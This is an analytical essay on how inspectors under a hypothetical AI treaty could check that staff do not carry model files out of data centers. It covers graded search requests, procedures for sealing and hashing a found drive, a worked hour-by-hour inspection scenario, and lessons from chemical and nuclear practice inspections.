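An AI treaty could resolve staff objections to searches by requiring inspectors to pass through the same detectors when entering and leaving. Employees would find it harder to call a search degrading if the inspectors had just gone through it themselves. The treaty would have to protect the inspectors' notes, though, because a host hiding violations would want to read them and could use a bag search as an excuse.

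### Outsiders on site in 2026

American AI companies became more willing to admit outsiders in autumn 2026. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies. Later that month six technology companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see.

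Anthropic acted first, in October, by hosting six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It gave them office space, company laptops and access to internal systems close to that of its own employees. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, except that Anthropic can remove material in a few narrow categories. METR may then explain publicly why it agrees or disagrees with a removal.

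On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. The evaluators' access can include model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed requiring such access by law.

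Letting an evaluator open a training checkpoint goes further in one respect than an exit search, because the evaluator learns far more than a guard who finds a drive. Such access also weakens the argument that no outsider can see these files without ruining the company.

But the companies chose these evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and at Anthropic the evaluators work on company laptops. The published accounts of these arrangements don't mention searching anyone. Neither the pledges nor the accord commits a government to admit foreign inspectors, and President Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" in November suggests that his administration would be reluctant to admit them.

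An episode from the same autumn suggests how staff might react to phone searches. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account, and the article gives no evidence that anyone searched a phone.

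Fear of searches should itself concern an inspectorate, because whistleblowers may be its best source on sites it doesn't know about. Their phones may hold messages they sent to the inspectorate. If inspectors open phones at the gate while the host's representatives watch, as Part II entitles the representatives to do, the search could expose the whistleblowers.

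## What inspectors could ask for, from least to most intrusive

Inspectors could ask for a good deal before asking to open a phone, which is close to the most intrusive request they could make. No treaty ranks the ways of checking people who leave a site, so the ranking below is our own. Its six requests are based on what treaty inspectors, data centers and secure sites already do, and it starts with the one staff would notice least.

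| Request | What it could reveal | Who would object most | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count and log people leaving | Unusual departures, such as 40 people going home at midnight | Staff, if the log includes names | Vehicle logs in chemical weapons inspections |
| See the operator's search records and drive inventory | Missing drives, gaps in footage, earlier finds | The operator | Inspectors' right to see relevant records |
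| Device lockers, and a signed declaration from everyone leaving | Which devices people admit to carrying | Staff, who lose their phones for the shift | Phone lockers at intelligence sites |
| The operator's guards run their normal exit search while inspectors watch | Drives that an honest search finds, and guards who wave people through | The operator, whose security methods become visible | Site staff taking chemical samples under observation |
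| Inspectors pick people at random and guards search them | Drives that a quick search of everyone misses | The people picked, and works councils | Random selection of rooms or buildings |
| Inspectors search people themselves | Drives that the guards would ignore | The host's government, its courts and the staff | Almost none |

### From a tally at the gate to a search by inspectors

Inspectors under Part X already log vehicles, and adding people on foot would be a small step. Tucker describes a trial inspection at a chemical plant that coincided with a change of shift. Dozens of vehicles left, more than the inspectors could check, so they concentrated on tankers and trucks carrying drums. With a log of who left, they would at least have known whom to interview the next day. Inspectors could record badge numbers and times instead of names, while the operator keeps the list that links numbers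 to people.

Asking for records would need the least new law. Under the general rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may inspect any documentation and records they consider relevant. Past search records would also give them a baseline. If guards normally find two forgotten phones a week but found none after the notice arrived, either the staff have become careful or the guards have stopped looking. But the inspectorate would need people who can read such records. According to Tucker, the chemical weapons inspectorate didn't recruit experts in forensic computing in 2002.

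A signed declaration gives honest people a chance to hand over a forgotten memory card before the search and makes a hidden one harder to explain, though it won't stop someone who is willing to lie. Inspectors already accept similar rules for themselves. UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from the British government office that handles chemical weapons inspections, describes officials checking that the inspectors' hard drives are blank before the team leaves. Podvig (2023), in *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, reports on a practice inspection in Switzerland whose rules barred inspectors from using personal electronics at the site.

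The watched search follows the practice in chemical inspections, where the host's staff normally take samples at the inspectors' request while the inspectors stand by. Part X confines exit monitoring to a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, but the operator's metal detectors are probably inside the building. The host would therefore have to agree to let inspectors stand at the detectors as soon as they arrive. Inspectors should also be able to carry a test data drive through the detectors at the start of each shift, because a host could secretly turn down the sensitivity.

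Random selection allows a more thorough search of fewer people. The two sides could make the draw together. Each writes a digit on a card, they turn the cards over at the same moment, and the guards search everyone in the queue whose badge number ends in the last digit of the sum. As long as one side picks its digit at random, the other can't steer the result. The draw has to come after people have joined the queue, or someone carrying a drive could wait for a draw that doesn't select them. In a shift of 240, the draw would select about 24 people. Four guards, each searching one person at a time for five minutes, could finish in half an hour.

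Giving every staff member an equal chance of being searched may be a poor use of that half hour. In the fictional inspection that Tucker's workshop discussed, the host let inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. Random selection works best where the rooms look alike and have the same purpose, and some participants thought it was probably the wrong technique there. A storage administrator and a cleaner don't have the same access to a model, so inspectors should ask for a separate draw, with higher odds, for people who can reach the model's files.

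Only a search by the inspectors themselves fully removes the need to trust the guards. The chemical rules offer a narrow precedent, since they let inspectors take samples themselves if the host has agreed in advance. But people, unlike samples, have legal rights that limit searches, and those limits would be hardest to overcome for this request. Negotiators could keep it for cases where a milder request has failed. For example, if the guards miss the test drive twice, the inspectors could take over the bag check for the rest of the day, but could not pat anyone down.

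The watched search is probably the most that many hosts would accept in advance. It is also the least intrusive request that lets someone independent of the host observe the bags being searched.

### When a guard finds a drive

When a search turns up a drive, the host fears that the inspectors planted it or will copy it, and the inspectors fear that the host will swap it.

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have dealt with the same problem. At nuclear sites, IAEA inspectors watch the operator take samples and can obtain duplicates. They also put seals on containers, and in the European Union they share some seals with Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate. In chemical inspections, the host may keep part of every sample and watch the analysis on site. If a sample has to leave the site, at least two approved laboratories analyse it. The inspectors' equipment arrives in Britain in sealed bags,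 according to UKNA, and the team locks and seals its workroom whenever the room is empty.

Applied to a drive, these practices suggest the following procedure:

1. The guard lays the drive on a table in view of an inspector, a representative of the host and the person who carried it. Nobody plugs it in.
2. Both sides photograph the drive and write down its serial number, the time and the carrier's badge number.
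3. They put it in a tamper-evident bag, and each side adds its own seal. The bag goes into a box with two locks, one for each side, in front of a camera.
4. They agree in writing which questions the examination may answer.
5. They check and open the seals together, then connect the drive to an isolated computer through a write blocker, which lets the computer read the drive but not change it.
6. After the examination they seal the drive again. It stays in the host's country until they have settled the matter.

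Duplicating a drive, as a chemist might split a sample, would create another copy of the model, and the host would be unlikely to agree to that. A hash of the whole drive can replace the duplicate, because it would expose any later change. Computing it for a full 2-terabyte drive at 200 MB per second takes about 2.8 hours. Some solid-state drives clear out deleted data whenever they have power, which can change this hash even if nobody has touched the files, so the two sides should hash each file as well.

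The agreed question could be as narrow as whether any file matches a declared one. The "blinding" software on chemical inspectors' instruments can be similarly restrictive. At the strictest of its five levels, it reports only whether a banned-list chemical is present. Tucker notes that the analyst then can't tell an exact match from a partial one, or even whether the machine is working. For drives, both sides could test the computer beforehand with one file that should match and one that shouldn't.

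### What a hash cannot settle

A match identifies the file, but many matches wouldn't point to a treaty violation. An engineer may have taken home a published model to try it out, or she may be stealing a declared model that her employer hasn't released. A match would hurt the host if the file were a checkpoint whose hash the inspectorate had recorded earlier and which the host now claims never existed.

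If nothing matches, the inspectors have learned very little. The host may have compressed the model, or may never have declared it, in which case there is no hash to compare. Inspectors would then need another agreed question, such as whether the file is an AI model with more than a certain number of weights. Software can often read this from the file's header, an opening section that lists the model's parts and their dimensions, and report only yes or no. A yes wouldn't establish how much computation was used to train the model.

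Encryption defeats both methods, because the same model encrypted with two different keys becomes two files with different hashes, and the header is unreadable. Inspectors can ask the host to unlock the drive on the isolated computer and then hash the contents. But some encryption programs accept two passwords that open different sets of files on the same drive. The host could unlock 30 gigabytes of holiday photos and leave the model hidden in what looks like empty space. These programs also fill unused space with random data, so the inspectors couldn't prove that anything was hidden there.

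### When someone refuses

People may have religious or medical reasons to refuse a search, or may dislike being searched on behalf of a foreign government. If 2% of innocent staff refuse for such reasons, that is six people out of 300, so a single refusal is weak evidence that someone is hiding a drive.

The guards should offer alternatives. Someone who objects to a bag search could leave the bag in a sealed locker and walk through the metal detector without it. Someone who objects to being touched could ask for a private room or a guard of the same sex. If someone turns down every offer and walks out, the inspectors should record their badge number, job, the time and any reason they gave, and ask the host for camera footage of their shift. The inspectors should also ask to interview them.

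The chemical weapons rules treat refused interviews similarly. Inspectors may note the refusal, and any explanation, in the part of their report on the host's cooperation. The Swiss experiment had a procedure for refused access. When the hosts wouldn't open a bunker that was missing from the site plan, the inspectors photographed and measured its door. They concluded that the bunker was identical to the declared storage bunkers, and in their report they referred the matter to the body that would oversee the treaty.

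A refusal by the host deserves more weight than one by an employee. Podvig argues that on-site inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that the most reliable sign of a violation has been a state's unwillingness to cooperate. Refusing can also have consequences for the host. In Britain, a company that doesn't give chemical inspectors sufficient access can be prosecuted. If inspectors can't resolve a question because they lacked access or records, they may report an "uncertainty", which UKNA describes as very rare and highly visible to other member states.

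Inspectors should also look at who refuses to be searched and when. One cleaner refusing means little, but if five of the site's eight storage administrators refuse on the same evening, someone may have told them to.

### A declared site, hour by hour

Suppose a declared data center has 300 staff, with 240 on the day shift and 60 on the night shift. Its guards already search everyone who leaves. The host has agreed in advance to let inspectors watch these searches, to keep all footage and logs from the moment of notice, and to follow the procedure for found drives. The other deadlines come from Part X on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

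| Hours after notice | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, 7:00 | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see and stops deleting footage and logs |
| 12 | Monday, 19:00 | The team lands. The day shift goes home, with only the operator's guards at the exit |
| 24 | Tuesday, 7:00 | The night shift goes home. The host must by now be logging vehicles |
| 35 | Tuesday, 18:00 | The team reaches the site, an hour before the deadline, and carries a test drive through each detector |
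| 36 | Tuesday, 19:00 | The day shift leaves through four lanes while inspectors watch |
| 36¼ | Tuesday, 19:15 | A guard finds a portable drive in a storage technician's lunch bag |
| 38 | Tuesday, 21:00 | The briefing ends and the team gets access to the site |
| 38½ | Tuesday, 21:30 | Both sides open the seals and start reading the drive |
| 41½ | Wednesday, 0:30 | The computer reports that no file matches the declared list |
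| 122 | Saturday, 9:00 | The 84 hours of inspection end |

Each lane takes 24 seconds per person, so the 240 people on the day shift get out in 24 minutes. The guards also find three phones whose owners forgot to put them in a locker. They hand the phones back, because nothing else about those people is suspicious and the agreement doesn't allow phone searches.

The drive contains one encrypted file of 610 gigabytes. The operator says that it is a customer's backup and that only the customer has the key. The inspectors check the logs and find that someone connected a drive to an administrator's workstation on Monday at 10:20 and removed it 51 minutes later. That is how long it takes to copy 610 gigabytes at 200 megabytes per second. The match doesn't prove that the file is a model, since a backup of the same size would take just as long.

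An innocent operator can resolve this by naming the customer, who can unlock the file on the isolated computer. If no customer has come forward by Saturday morning, the drive stays under both seals and the inspectors report an unresolved question. Their preliminary report is due within 72 hours of their return to headquarters. The accusing state will probably hear about the drive much sooner, because the inspectors must keep its observer informed and the observer may contact the embassy at any time.

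The host in this case was careless, since it could have sent the drive out with the day shift on Monday evening. Footage from that evening might show the search, but the operator's own guards would be doing it. Tucker reports that the chemical weapons inspectorate considers a host's monitoring of its own exits "utterly lacking in credibility".

The agreement still helped, because without it the inspectors would have had to stand outside the perimeter and watch the technician walk past with her lunch. With the same shifts every day, they can watch about 1,200 departures before the inspection ends, so anyone who still plans to take out a copy has to get it past them.

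At an undeclared site with the same staff and no agreement, the inspectors might not reach the gate until 7:00 on Wednesday or get inside until 7:00 on Saturday. By then people would have left the site about 1,500 times, and the inspectors would have had no right to search any of them. The host would not have to keep footage or let anyone near its detectors. If a guard found a drive, the host could return it to its owner without telling the inspectors.

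### What practice inspections have tested

No state has ever requested a real challenge inspection, according to UKNA's guide, but Tucker writes that eight countries had held trial inspections by 2002, all with teams of about ten people. In a Brazilian exercise, some inspectors spoke Spanish but no Portuguese and understood only about three quarters of what they heard. That would seriously hamper inspectors listening to a staff member explain why she is carrying a drive. In British trials, inspectors became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful.

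The Menzingen experiment took place on 8 March 2023 at a former air defence base. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, organised it with Swiss and academic partners to test ways of checking that a site holds no nuclear weapons. Six people played the inspectors, six played the hosts and six observed.

The exercise barely tested staff searches. Its rules forbade the host from moving containers or vehicles large enough to hold a weapon, but did not cover pockets or bags. The inspectors were meant to seal the objects they had chosen for radiation measurements, but the organisers skipped this step because others had already studied it thoroughly.

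The rules on devices are more useful for an AI inspection, although they applied to the inspectors. One radiation detector ran on software stored on a microSD card. The detector was not allowed a wireless connection, and the inspectors couldn't have the card back after the measurement. Negotiators could copy these rules for any computer that inspectors use to examine a drive.

The experiment also produced a false alarm. Radiation measurements showed an anomaly at a container that the organisers had left empty, so the inspectors reported that they couldn't confirm the absence of nuclear weapons. Podvig's main lesson is that inspectors need to know what is normal at a site before they measure anything. At a data center, that would include how many drives people carry out in an ordinary week.

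In the experiment, the inspectors gave notice of their point of entry but named the site only after they had arrived, and reached it about 90 minutes later. This approach could shorten the host's warning, because a host with 40 data centers wouldn't know in advance which one the inspectors would visit. But a violator knows which of its sites have something to hide, and Podvig expects it to start clearing them out as soon as any notice arrives.

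Nobody needs a treaty to run a similar trial at a data center. Military sites already hold exercises on this scale. About 65 people took part in one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah in August 2018, according to the U.S. Army's *Dugway exercise prepares U.S. for chemical treaty challenge*, and JB Charleston, another American military site, rehearsed a challenge inspection in front of foreign observers. An operator that already searches its staff could run a trial over a few shifts and measure:

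- how many hidden drives the guards find, and how long the queue gets
- how often inspectors notice when a guard has secret orders to let a carrier through
- how many people refuse, and which alternatives they accept
- how many innocent drives turn up, and how many of them a hash comparison can clear
- how long it takes to seal and examine a drive, and whether a skilled team can open the seals unnoticed
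- whether a person playing a dishonest inspector can plant a drive or carry one out.

The test with the disloyal guard matters most because operators have no reason of their own to check whether outsiders would notice guards who have orders to look away. They already have reason to check whether their guards catch thieves.
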